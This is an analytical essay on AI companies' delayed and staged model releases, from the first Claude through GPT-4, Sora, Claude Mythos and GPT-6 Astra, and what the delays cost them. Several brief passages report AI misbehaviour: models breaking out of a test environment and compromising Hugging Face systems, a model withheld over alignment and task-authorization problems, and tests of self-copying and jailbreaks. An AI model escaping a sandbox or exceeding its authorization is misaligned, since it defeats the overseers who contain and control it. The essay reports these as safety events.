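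Amodei's claim is fair if he means that Anthropic gave up a chance at very large gains. But his remark about ceding the lead in consumer AI is right only if Claude would otherwise have taken and kept that lead. Anthropic was a small company with an unfinished service, and its better-funded rival could respond in weeks, so Anthropic would more likely than not have ended up second anyway.

### Whether the restraint delayed the race

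Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected the decision "was the right thing to do", but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He has never claimed that it prevented a race. It can hardly have given the world more than the few extra months he later guessed, since ChatGPT came out about three months after the decision.

OpenAI seems to have heard about Claude anyway, which may have reduced the benefit of not releasing it. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had two related projects in 2022. Some employees were working on a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, a co-founder, was building a chat interface. Officials had considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. Then, in mid-November, rumors of Anthropic's chatbot reached Altman, who told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. One of the four recalled him saying, "We got to ship this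 in two weeks."

If they are right, Anthropic delayed the start of the race by about three months by holding Claude back, compared with a release at the end of August. But it also brought the start forward by more than three months by building Claude and failing to keep it secret, compared with a world in which OpenAI heard nothing and launched in March 2023. On this reckoning, the two effects roughly cancel out, and the race began at about the time it would have if Anthropic had never trained Claude.

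The story is plausible but unproven. The witnesses are anonymous and were recalling events from three and a half years earlier. Schulman did not respond to Reuters. Officials had only considered the March 2023 date. So much of the work was already under way that OpenAI might well have launched in January without any rumor. The suspicion is older than the Reuters report. In a 2023 online discussion of Anthropic's essay, one commentator estimated a roughly 30% chance that ChatGPT owed much to someone at OpenAI seeing or hearing about a demonstration of Claude.

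The rumor also suggests a weakness in keeping restraint private. Amodei told Perrigo that his decision resembled the prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player knows that the other can hold back. Altman apparently heard that a rival had a chatbot, and there is no sign he heard that the rival meant to keep it off the market, so it would have looked to him like a product about to launch. Anthropic did not explain the decision in its essay until March 2023, too late to influence OpenAI's choice. An announcement in the summer of 2022 might have reassured OpenAI, but it would also have advertised how good chatbots had become, which Anthropic was trying to avoid.

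### Whether Anthropic promised not to lead

The 2022 decision led some people to think Anthropic had a general rule against pushing the frontier. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, wrote in a public post, since taken down, that he believed it had such a policy. Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, reportedly had the same impression. The essayist Gwern recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. It left him thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its research, release only "second-best models", and catch up only after another company had raised the standard.

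An Anthropic employee who joined in 2023 wrote that colleagues had certainly talked about thinking carefully about when to release models, but that it was "always extremely clear", at least to him, that these were thoughts about strategy and not commitments. Other employees reportedly described holding back as the company's practice at the time, but never an explicit policy. Asked directly whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, the company reportedly said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art on release.

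Investors who cared about safety may prefer to think that Amodei misled them than that they misunderstood him, and employees have an interest in defending their employer. A remark reported a year before Claude 3, before the dispute over whether Anthropic had broken a promise, is therefore more useful. Soon after the March 2023 essay appeared, a reader, quoting from memory, reported that an Anthropic employee had recently described the company's aim as staying near the front in capabilities but "not at the actual front of the pack", so as not to speed up the race.

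Anthropic probably intended to stay slightly behind in 2022 and early 2023, and Amodei probably said so to people whose support he wanted. The evidence that he promised it is people's memories of what he told them. In its essay, the company wrote only that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrations, which commits it to very little. Still, the difference between a plan and a promise mattered a great deal to the investors and others he was talking to, and if several of them misunderstood him in the same way, he was at best unclear.

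### Release dates from Claude 1 to Claude 3

A company's releases are another test of whether it only follows its rivals. If it does, it should hold back a model that is ahead of every public model and release one that is level or behind.

| Date | Anthropic's position | What a rule of following required | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Ahead of the public state of the art, by its own account | Hold back | Kept Claude private |
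| March 2023 | Close to the public state of the art, then behind GPT-4, which came out the same month | Release allowed | Released Claude |
| July 2023 | Behind GPT-4 | Release allowed | Released Claude 2 |
| March 2024 | Slightly ahead of GPT-4 | Hold back | Released Claude 3 Opus |

Only the first and last rows are very informative, because a company that is behind would release its models with or without such a rule. Anthropic was ahead in the summer of 2022, when it delayed release, and again in March 2024 (February 29, by Epoch AI's dating), when it released without waiting.

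Both March releases are open to some debate. Anthropic wrote in its essay that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed, which suggests that it still thought Claude was slightly ahead a few days before GPT-4 appeared. If so, it was already bending a strict rule in 2023. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index was within the measurement error, so the two models could be considered level, though Anthropic reportedly believed that Claude 3 was noticeably ahead.

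Amodei's phrase "one-time overhang" explains the timing of Anthropic's release decisions better than a standing rule does. A release in 2022 would have shown the public for the first time what chatbots could do. By 2024 the public already knew, so a slightly better chatbot would have added much less to the race. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, also tied releases to how dangerous a model was, regardless of what competitors had released. Amodei may still have promised more in October 2022, but if he did, Anthropic did not keep the promise with the first model that would have tested it.

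The year that Anthropic spent behind GPT-4 provides little evidence about its restraint, because for most of 2023 the company probably could not have beaten GPT-4 if it had tried. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and Anthropic released it less than six months after Amazon's investment. The company also grew to several hundred people between early 2023 and the spring of 2024.

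## Delayed and staged releases and what rivals did in the meantime

Anthropic kept the first Claude entirely private after finishing it, but developers rarely do this and more often release a model in stages. OpenAI set the pattern in 2019 with GPT-2. It feared people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released smaller versions first. It released the largest version that November, after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller ones.

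OpenAI had few competitors in 2019. From 2022 on, a rival usually had something similar on the market before the delay was over.

| Model | Shown or finished | General release | Reason given | What rivals released in between | About a year after release, or after the first showing if release took longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, images) | April 2022 | September 2022 | Misuse and bias | Midjourney in July, Stable Diffusion in August | OpenAI was launching DALL-E 3, but most AI images came from Stable Diffusion |
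| Imagen (Google, images) | May 2022 | Cloud customers during 2023, Google's chatbot in February 2024 | Harmful training data, bias and misuse | DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion | Google was just beginning to offer Imagen to cloud customers, and all three rivals were open to the public |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, text) | August 2022 | March 2023 | Safety testing and training | Nothing as capable | Claude 3 Opus had just edged past GPT-4, but OpenAI had far more revenue than Anthropic |
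| Voice Engine (OpenAI, voice cloning) | March 2024 | None within a year | Impersonation, especially in an election year | ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning | OpenAI still had only a small trial, and investors valued ElevenLabs at $3.3 billion |
| Sora (OpenAI, video) | February 2024 | December 2024 | Impersonation and misinformation, later also quality and computing power | Kling, Luma's Dream Machine and Runway's Gen-3 | OpenAI had a popular app built on Sora 2, with Google and Kling as strong competitors |
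| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight text) | Announced March 2025 | August 2025 | Nobody can recall published weights | Kimi K2 and new Qwen models from China | Chinese developers had the best open-weight models |

### Image generators in 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on April 6, 2022. It had removed violent and sexual images from the training data, and at first gave access to only a few hundred people, many of them employees or their acquaintances. In May it began admitting about 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. By then users had made three million images, and OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared.

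Google published its paper on Imagen on May 23. In Google's own tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. But Google released neither the model nor a demo. Its researchers had trained Imagen partly on a collection of web images that included pornography and racist stereotypes, and they concluded that the model was not suitable for public use.

Two smaller companies did not wait. Midjourney opened its image generator to everyone in July. By August 22, anyone could download the weights of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and run it for free on a home computer with a good graphics card. Users could remove its filter against sexual images by editing a few lines of code. Within weeks, programmers had built Stable Diffusion into image editors. They also adapted DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image generator a particular person's face from a handful of photographs. Google's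 researchers had invented DreamBooth for Imagen and published the method but not the model, so outsiders used it to improve Stable Diffusion, a competitor.

OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list on September 28, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's weights became available. OpenAI said that better filters and lessons from early users had made this possible. That explanation may well be true, because OpenAI had started inviting a million people from the list in July, before Stable Diffusion was out. Competition probably sped up a release that was already under way. In mid-October, Stability AI said that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded Stable Diffusion, and announced $101 million in new funding.

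A year later, Everypixel Journal, an online magazine about AI images, estimated that people had made more than 15 billion pictures with AI, about 80% of them with Stable Diffusion or services built on it and under a billion with DALL-E 2. The figures are rough, pieced together from company announcements, but the gap is too wide for counting errors to explain. The delay can't explain all of it either, because DALL-E 2 was open to everyone for most of that year. Users had to pay for most DALL-E 2 images and could not modify the model, so Stable Diffusion would probably have spread widely even if OpenAI had opened DALL-E 2 in April.

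Safety concerns seem to have determined how quickly OpenAI widened access to DALL-E 2, at least in the first months, when it admitted people in small groups and reviewed what they made. Computing costs may have mattered more once it was inviting a million people, which is also when it began charging. Google's safety argument for withholding Imagen weakened over time. In May 2022, withholding it kept a powerful tool away from people who wanted to make fake or abusive pictures. After August, those people could use Stable Diffusion, so Google was mainly protecting itself from embarrassment and perhaps from lawsuits. The legal risk was real, since Getty Images sued Stability AI in early 2023 for training on its photographs.

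OpenAI's late start did not keep it out of the image market permanently. In March 2025 it added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and it said more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in about the first week. Hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT by then, which was more useful to OpenAI than an early lead in images would have been.

### GPT-4

GPT-4 is the best example of a long delay that did little harm to its developer. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. In September 2022, six months before the release, Bill Gates watched it correctly answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced high-school biology exam.

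OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, describes the safety work done before release. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and international security, tried to get dangerous or false answers out of the model. METR tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found in preliminary trials that it could not do so effectively. OpenAI then used the experts' findings in training. Besides using human ratings, it had a copy of GPT-4 check answers against written rules, and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By OpenAI's measurements, the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for forbidden content.

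Some of this work would have been necessary anyway, because RLHF, which LaMDA had lacked, also makes a model more useful. So OpenAI spent the seven months partly on safety testing and partly on finishing the product. A shortage of computing power limited the release but probably did not set the date. OpenAI warned that it would be severely short of capacity, and it capped how many messages even paying subscribers could send.

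Competition does not seem to have cut the testing short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the month it had reportedly been considering before it rushed out ChatGPT. But a staged release protects the public only if the developer's partners also keep to the stages, and Microsoft gave some of the public an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which opened to testers on February 7, ran on that version, though Microsoft confirmed this only in March. The chatbot insulted some users and declared its love to a New York Times columnist, and within ten days Microsoft had limited conversations to five questions.

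OpenAI also considered waiting longer but launched in March. The system card says that OpenAI asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between AI companies, and that they expected a further six months' delay and a quieter announcement to slow the race.

No competitor released a model as good as GPT-4 during the seven months OpenAI held it back, or for about a year after its release. If OpenAI had released it in August 2022, and rivals had progressed exactly as they did, it would have led for about 18 months instead of 12. The actual loss was probably smaller, because an earlier release would also have shown rivals sooner what was possible. OpenAI also had ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model but was gaining users faster than any competitor, and few developers could count on having both such a long technical lead and such a fast-growing product.

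### Voice Engine, Sora and the open-weight model

OpenAI says it developed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, in late 2022. It announced the tool in March 2024 but gave only a small group of partners access, citing the danger of impersonation in an election year. That January, voters in New Hampshire had already received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. A company that detects fake audio traced the voice to tools made by ElevenLabs, a startup that had sold voice cloning since early 2023.

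Safety was probably the main reason OpenAI held back Voice Engine. OpenAI was already using the same technology for ChatGPT's preset voices, so quality and computing power cannot have been the main obstacles. Lawsuits were also a risk, as OpenAI learned in May 2024 when Scarlett Johansson objected to a ChatGPT voice that she said sounded like hers. A year after the announcement, OpenAI had still not released the tool to the public, while ElevenLabs' valuation had tripled since the start of 2024. OpenAI may have given up a good business, but it was small compared with ChatGPT, which made it easier for OpenAI to stay cautious.

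OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, giving access at first to safety testers and some artists, and released it almost ten months later, on December 9. When users asked at the end of October what was taking so long, its product chief, Kevin Weil, said the company still had to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and scale up its computing power. Computing power seems to have mattered a great deal, since OpenAI had to stop accepting new users on the first day because of demand, even though it had launched a faster version called Sora Turbo. It also barred most users from uploading pictures of people, which suggests it could have handled the worst impersonation risks earlier by restricting that one feature. Legal risk seems to have affected where Sora launched more than when, since OpenAI left out the European Union and Britain at first.

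Meanwhile, the Chinese company Kuaishou released its video generator Kling in June, and the American startups Luma and Runway followed within weeks. In December, a week after Sora's release, Google presented Veo 2, which people preferred to Sora in Google's own comparisons. OpenAI lost a clear lead because of the delay. Sora's videos had looked far better than anything else in February but were only competitive by December. But if OpenAI lacked the computing power to serve the public in the spring, most of that loss was not due to caution.

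OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in 2025, but only the second delay was for safety. In June, Altman put off the release because the research team had made an unexpected advance and needed more time. Samaa TV reported that observers expected the model to reason about as well as OpenAI's o-series models. On July 11, Altman delayed the release again for more safety tests. He told the public that "once weights are released, they can't be recalled", according to Analytics Insight. A company can fix problems it discovers in a hosted model, but not in copies on other people's computers.

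OpenAI's researchers trained the model further, as an attacker might, to make it as good as possible at biological and cyber tasks. They then checked whether it reached the level of danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls "High". It did not, and OpenAI released two versions under the name gpt-oss on August 5, after a safety delay of 25 days.

The Chinese startup Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's second postponement, and Alibaba published several new Qwen models later that month. Despite the timing, OpenAI probably wasn't using the delay to make its model match Kimi K2, since 25 days is a short time for that and the tests it published were the ones an open release called for. Chinese developers soon led in open-weight models, but that had more to do with how often they released new ones than with OpenAI's delay in the summer of 2025.

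### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities on its own. It gave the model to eleven other organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the purpose was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

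Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available, but hoped to offer similar models once it had better safeguards. Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the risks were credible and that the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

Others doubted that safety was the motive. In May, *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) described a growing suspicion that Anthropic couldn't handle the demand, as its services had become notoriously unreliable. Anthropic replied that its reasons were purely about safety. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* reports a later version of the theory, that large new computing deals made a wider release possible in June. Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* includes an older complaint, that AI companies have spent seven years (which would date the practice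 to GPT-2) scaring people about a model, enjoying the publicity and then releasing it.

Anthropic was certainly short of computing power, but that does not explain who got access to Mythos Preview. When it released a model of this class to everyone in June, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would restore subscription access when capacity allowed. A company that only lacks capacity can ration a product by price, and Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay its price of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Instead, it restricted the model to defenders and promised them up to $100 million in free use. The shortage may have made the restriction easier to accept.

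The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was about as capable as the restricted model but had filters that pass risky questions to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it had made the filters too broad to release the model sooner. They covered most biology and chemistry questions, for example, including harmless ones, so some customers got a worse product. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats the filters on many kinds of request) in more than 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

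Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* addresses the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable if Mythos was so dangerous. The answer is mostly that Fable has filters. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but they differ in what they will help with. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, has stayed restricted, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still offered the latest version only to organizations the company had vetted. The staged release has become a permanent division between two groups of customers.

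Anthropic did not lose its capability lead by withholding Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 beat competing models from OpenAI and Google on every benchmark in Anthropic's own comparison. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially, which is plausible because it could have charged a high price for the best model available. Even so, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, while the restriction was still in force.

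On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the company shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recounts. Officials feared that hostile users would get around the safeguards, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 around July 1. Its own caution had not prevented another stoppage, and afterward it agreed to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release.

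### The Astra slowdown

That July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

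On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The company stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios said in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risks.

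OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not join the pause, arguing on August 14 that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had a strong reason not to look slow or reckless.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after the new security requirements were in place. By then it had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical, which it announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 within hours of that announcement, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to selected organizations and within days to paying ChatGPT users. It limited the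 most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

The slowdown lasted 27 days, from the warning to the release. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much later than planned Astra came out. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI had been releasing models less often than its rivals.

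The evidence that safety concerns set the release date is stronger here than for any of the earlier models. OpenAI stopped training as well as release, and a company short only of computing power would not leave an important training run idle. OpenAI also described the security work in detail, and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this work had caused great cost and delay to its research. But part of the pause was spent on repairs after an accident, which a company less concerned about safety might also have had to make. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without the pause.

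The slowdown did not leave OpenAI behind. A benchmark table that Anthropic published in November gives scores for both Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten tests of general abilities such as programming, office work and science, and Astra was ahead on seven. Anthropic had no reason to favor OpenAI's model, but it did have a reason to choose tests that would make its own newest model, Fable 5.2, look good, and Fable 5.2 beat Astra on all ten.

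Between those two Anthropic releases, in late September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model had been due in October and that internal tests had found problems with its alignment and with how it handled authorization for tasks. This decision may have hurt OpenAI more than the August slowdown did, because it left GPT-6 Astra as the company's best public model when Fable 5.2 came out. How much more depends on how good GPT-6.1 Astra was, and OpenAI's rivals and customers never learned that.

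On November 17, 75 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) says OpenAI reported that the new model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, at a twentieth of the cost. The comparison is not exact, because Fable's score excluded nine tasks on which its safeguards or other limits had triggered a switch to a substitute model, but OpenAI had clearly regained the lead within days or weeks of losing it.

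## Whether lost ground was recovered: capability, users and revenue

Google and Anthropic let OpenAI go first with a chatbot in 2022, and each has since had the most capable model on the market. Google's chatbot now has hundreds of millions of users, and Anthropic reports more revenue than OpenAI. But neither company regained exactly what it had lost, and caution was only one reason they fell behind.

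### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks wear out. Once most new models get nearly full marks on a test, it no longer shows which of them is better, and researchers move on to a harder one. Models from different years have therefore often taken different tests. Exam boards have the same problem with students who sat different papers, and Epoch AI uses one of their solutions, a statistical method called item response theory. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places models and benchmarks on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

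1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers estimate models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties from the scores models have achieved, without deciding in advance which benchmarks are hard. They can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

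A model's overall score doesn't show which subjects it is best at. Lee of Epoch AI calculated separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 points against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and its 170 in mathematics was a record. But in software engineering it scored 164, while Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that sells mainly to programmers can therefore rank second overall and still have the model its customers want.

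The scores are also uncertain by several points, and they change as new results come in. In one version of the data, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0, just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In the September 1, 2026 version, it gave Fable 5 a score of 162.5, which put it ahead. Whether Anthropic took the lead that June therefore depends on the version used.

The record of leaders leaves out unreleased models, which is its worst gap for studying caution. OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and invited outside researchers to test its safety, but did not release it until April 16, 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken the lead 16 days earlier. If OpenAI had released o3 in December, Google might not have led at all that spring. However, the released version differed from the one demonstrated, and OpenAI had also changed its product plans in the meantime.

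Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer case. While Anthropic restricted it to selected partners in the spring of 2026, OpenAI had the top public model, first GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 points and then GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. Mythos Preview has similar abilities to Fable 5. If it would also have scored about the same, Anthropic already had the best model in April and gave up first place in the rankings for about two months without falling behind in what it could build.

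### Who led, and for how long

Epoch AI's scores imply that the lead passed from one company to another eight times between GPT-4's release and the end of 2025. The margin is how far the new leading model scored above the one it displaced.

| Date | New leader | Model | Margin in points | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | – | 352 |
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
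| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 | 200 |
| March 31, 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |

OpenAI led on 860 of the 1,023 days in this period, Anthropic on 124 and Google on 39. Most changes of leader are uncertain because the error ranges of the old and new leaders overlap. The exception is September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models and moved almost seven points ahead.

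Individual models have led for much shorter periods than companies, because OpenAI often replaced its own best model. GPT-4 led for a year. After that, the longest lead was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median was about seven weeks. So since early 2024, a developer that lost the lead has usually had another chance at it within months, if it had a strong model nearly ready.

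The lead has kept changing. Anthropic took it in June 2026 with Fable 5, at least in the September version of the data, and OpenAI retook it in September with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 scored the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

The two companies are also close on other tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried both models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work and found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, such as law and chip design, but found it bad at software engineering. The paper called Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement but overrated.

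### What a three-month delay costs

Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a three-month delay equals 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5 points. On a benchmark where a is 0.2, for example, that is the difference between scoring 50% and 67%.

A three-month delay could have kept a model from taking the lead in 2025, when no model took it by as much as three points. If Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three months later, it would have been nearly three points behind OpenAI's o3-pro at release. With the same delay, Gemini 3 Pro would have been about three points behind GPT-5.3 Codex. If both had been delayed, Google would not have led on any day of 2025.

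OpenAI could delay GPT-4 without losing the lead because it had fewer close rivals. It held the model back for seven months, which also comes to 3.5 points at the slower pace of about 6 points a year before reasoning models. The best rival model from the first half of 2023 that Epoch AI has scored, Google's PaLM 2-L, was more than 11 points behind GPT-4. Losing 3.5 points would have made little difference to OpenAI in 2023, but it would have put Google behind twice in 2025.

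Converting a score gap into months of progress can easily mislead, as the latest figures show. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by five points, equivalent to more than four months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI closed that gap within eight days by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. That model was already far along when Fable 5.2 came out, so much of the gap reflected which company had released a model most recently.

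The calculation assumes that all work stops during a delay. If a company holds back a finished model while its researchers carry on with the next one, the next one can still arrive on time, and the company loses only the period in which it could have sold the first. A halt in training sets a company back more. In August 2026, 27 days passed between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the release. That would amount to a loss of about one point if all of OpenAI's research had stopped, but some of the work continued.

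It also assumes that rivals progress at the same speed whatever the cautious company does. A company that keeps its model private gives rivals no product to study and imitate and less reason to hurry, so they may progress more slowly. On the other hand, the frontier may now be rising faster than 14 points a year. Epoch AI's trend predicted about 168 points for mid-November 2026, and Fable 5.2's score was at the top of the range the researchers considered likely. At 20 points a year, a three-month delay would set the company back five points.

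A temporary delay can also have permanent effects if each advance helps fund the next. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys the computing power to produce better models. A company that enters the loop later has less money for each step. In that case, 3.5 points is an underestimate, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How Google caught up

Google was much further behind in 2023 than one would guess from the four months between the releases of ChatGPT and Bard. Epoch AI's scores show how Google closed the gap.

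| Google model | Release | Compared with the best public model |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 11 points behind |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 9 points behind |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 2 points behind |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated | September 2024 | 4 points behind |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2 points ahead |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 points ahead |

In April 2023, a few weeks after Bard opened to the public, Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain had invented the Transformer and built LaMDA. DeepMind, in London, had its own chatbot research and large models. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, led the new group, Google DeepMind. It worked on one family of models, Gemini, so the two teams no longer competed for computing power and staff.

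Gemini 1.0 appeared that December in three sizes. The middle one, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was still nine points below the nine-month-old GPT-4. Google did not release the largest until February 2024. Google did most of its catching up over the next few months. By May 2024, an improved Gemini 1.5 Pro was within two points of OpenAI's best model. The September update beat every earlier model except OpenAI's first reasoning models, which had come out 12 days before.

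Google first took the capability lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to March 31, 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT launched. That lead lasted 16 days, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead in November lasted 23 days.

Google had the chips and money to spend two years catching up. It has designed its own AI chips for about a decade and trained Gemini on them, so it depended less than its rivals on scarce Nvidia chips. Alphabet also made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and invested more than $50 billion that year in data centers and other long-term assets. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of that year. A startup 11 points behind in 2023 would have had to persuade investors to keep funding models that few people preferred.

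Noam Shazeer's return probably mattered, but it came after much of the recovery. In August 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the technology of his startup, Character.AI, and brought back him, Daniel De Freitas and some of their colleagues. Shazeer became one of Gemini's technical leaders. By then, Google had already closed most of the gap with OpenAI's ordinary chat models, so his return may have contributed more to Gemini 2.5 and the shift to reasoning than to the earlier progress. Google's refusal to release LaMDA was a large part of why he left, and the $2.7 billion is the clearest figure for what that refusal cost the company, although some of the money paid for other things, including the license and the shares of Character.AI's investors.

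Caution about chatbots seems to explain only a small part of the 28 months. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, it would still have needed a model as good as GPT-4 in 2023, which it did not have. A popular chatbot might have given Google's leaders a reason to build such a model sooner. But they knew how fast language models were improving, and they had divided their researchers between two groups for organizational reasons rather than for safety.

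### Gemini's users and ChatGPT's

Google took longer to attract users. According to documents from its antitrust trial, Gemini had about 350 million monthly users in March 2025, when Google estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million. Both figures come from Google, but they use the same measure.

In October 2025, Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app, which had grown partly because its image editor became popular in August. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT the same month. The gap was larger than these figures suggest, because some monthly users don't use a chatbot every week. ChatGPT's monthly total was probably around a billion.

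OpenAI still took the threat seriously. In early December 2025, two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro took the capability lead, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT about three years earlier.

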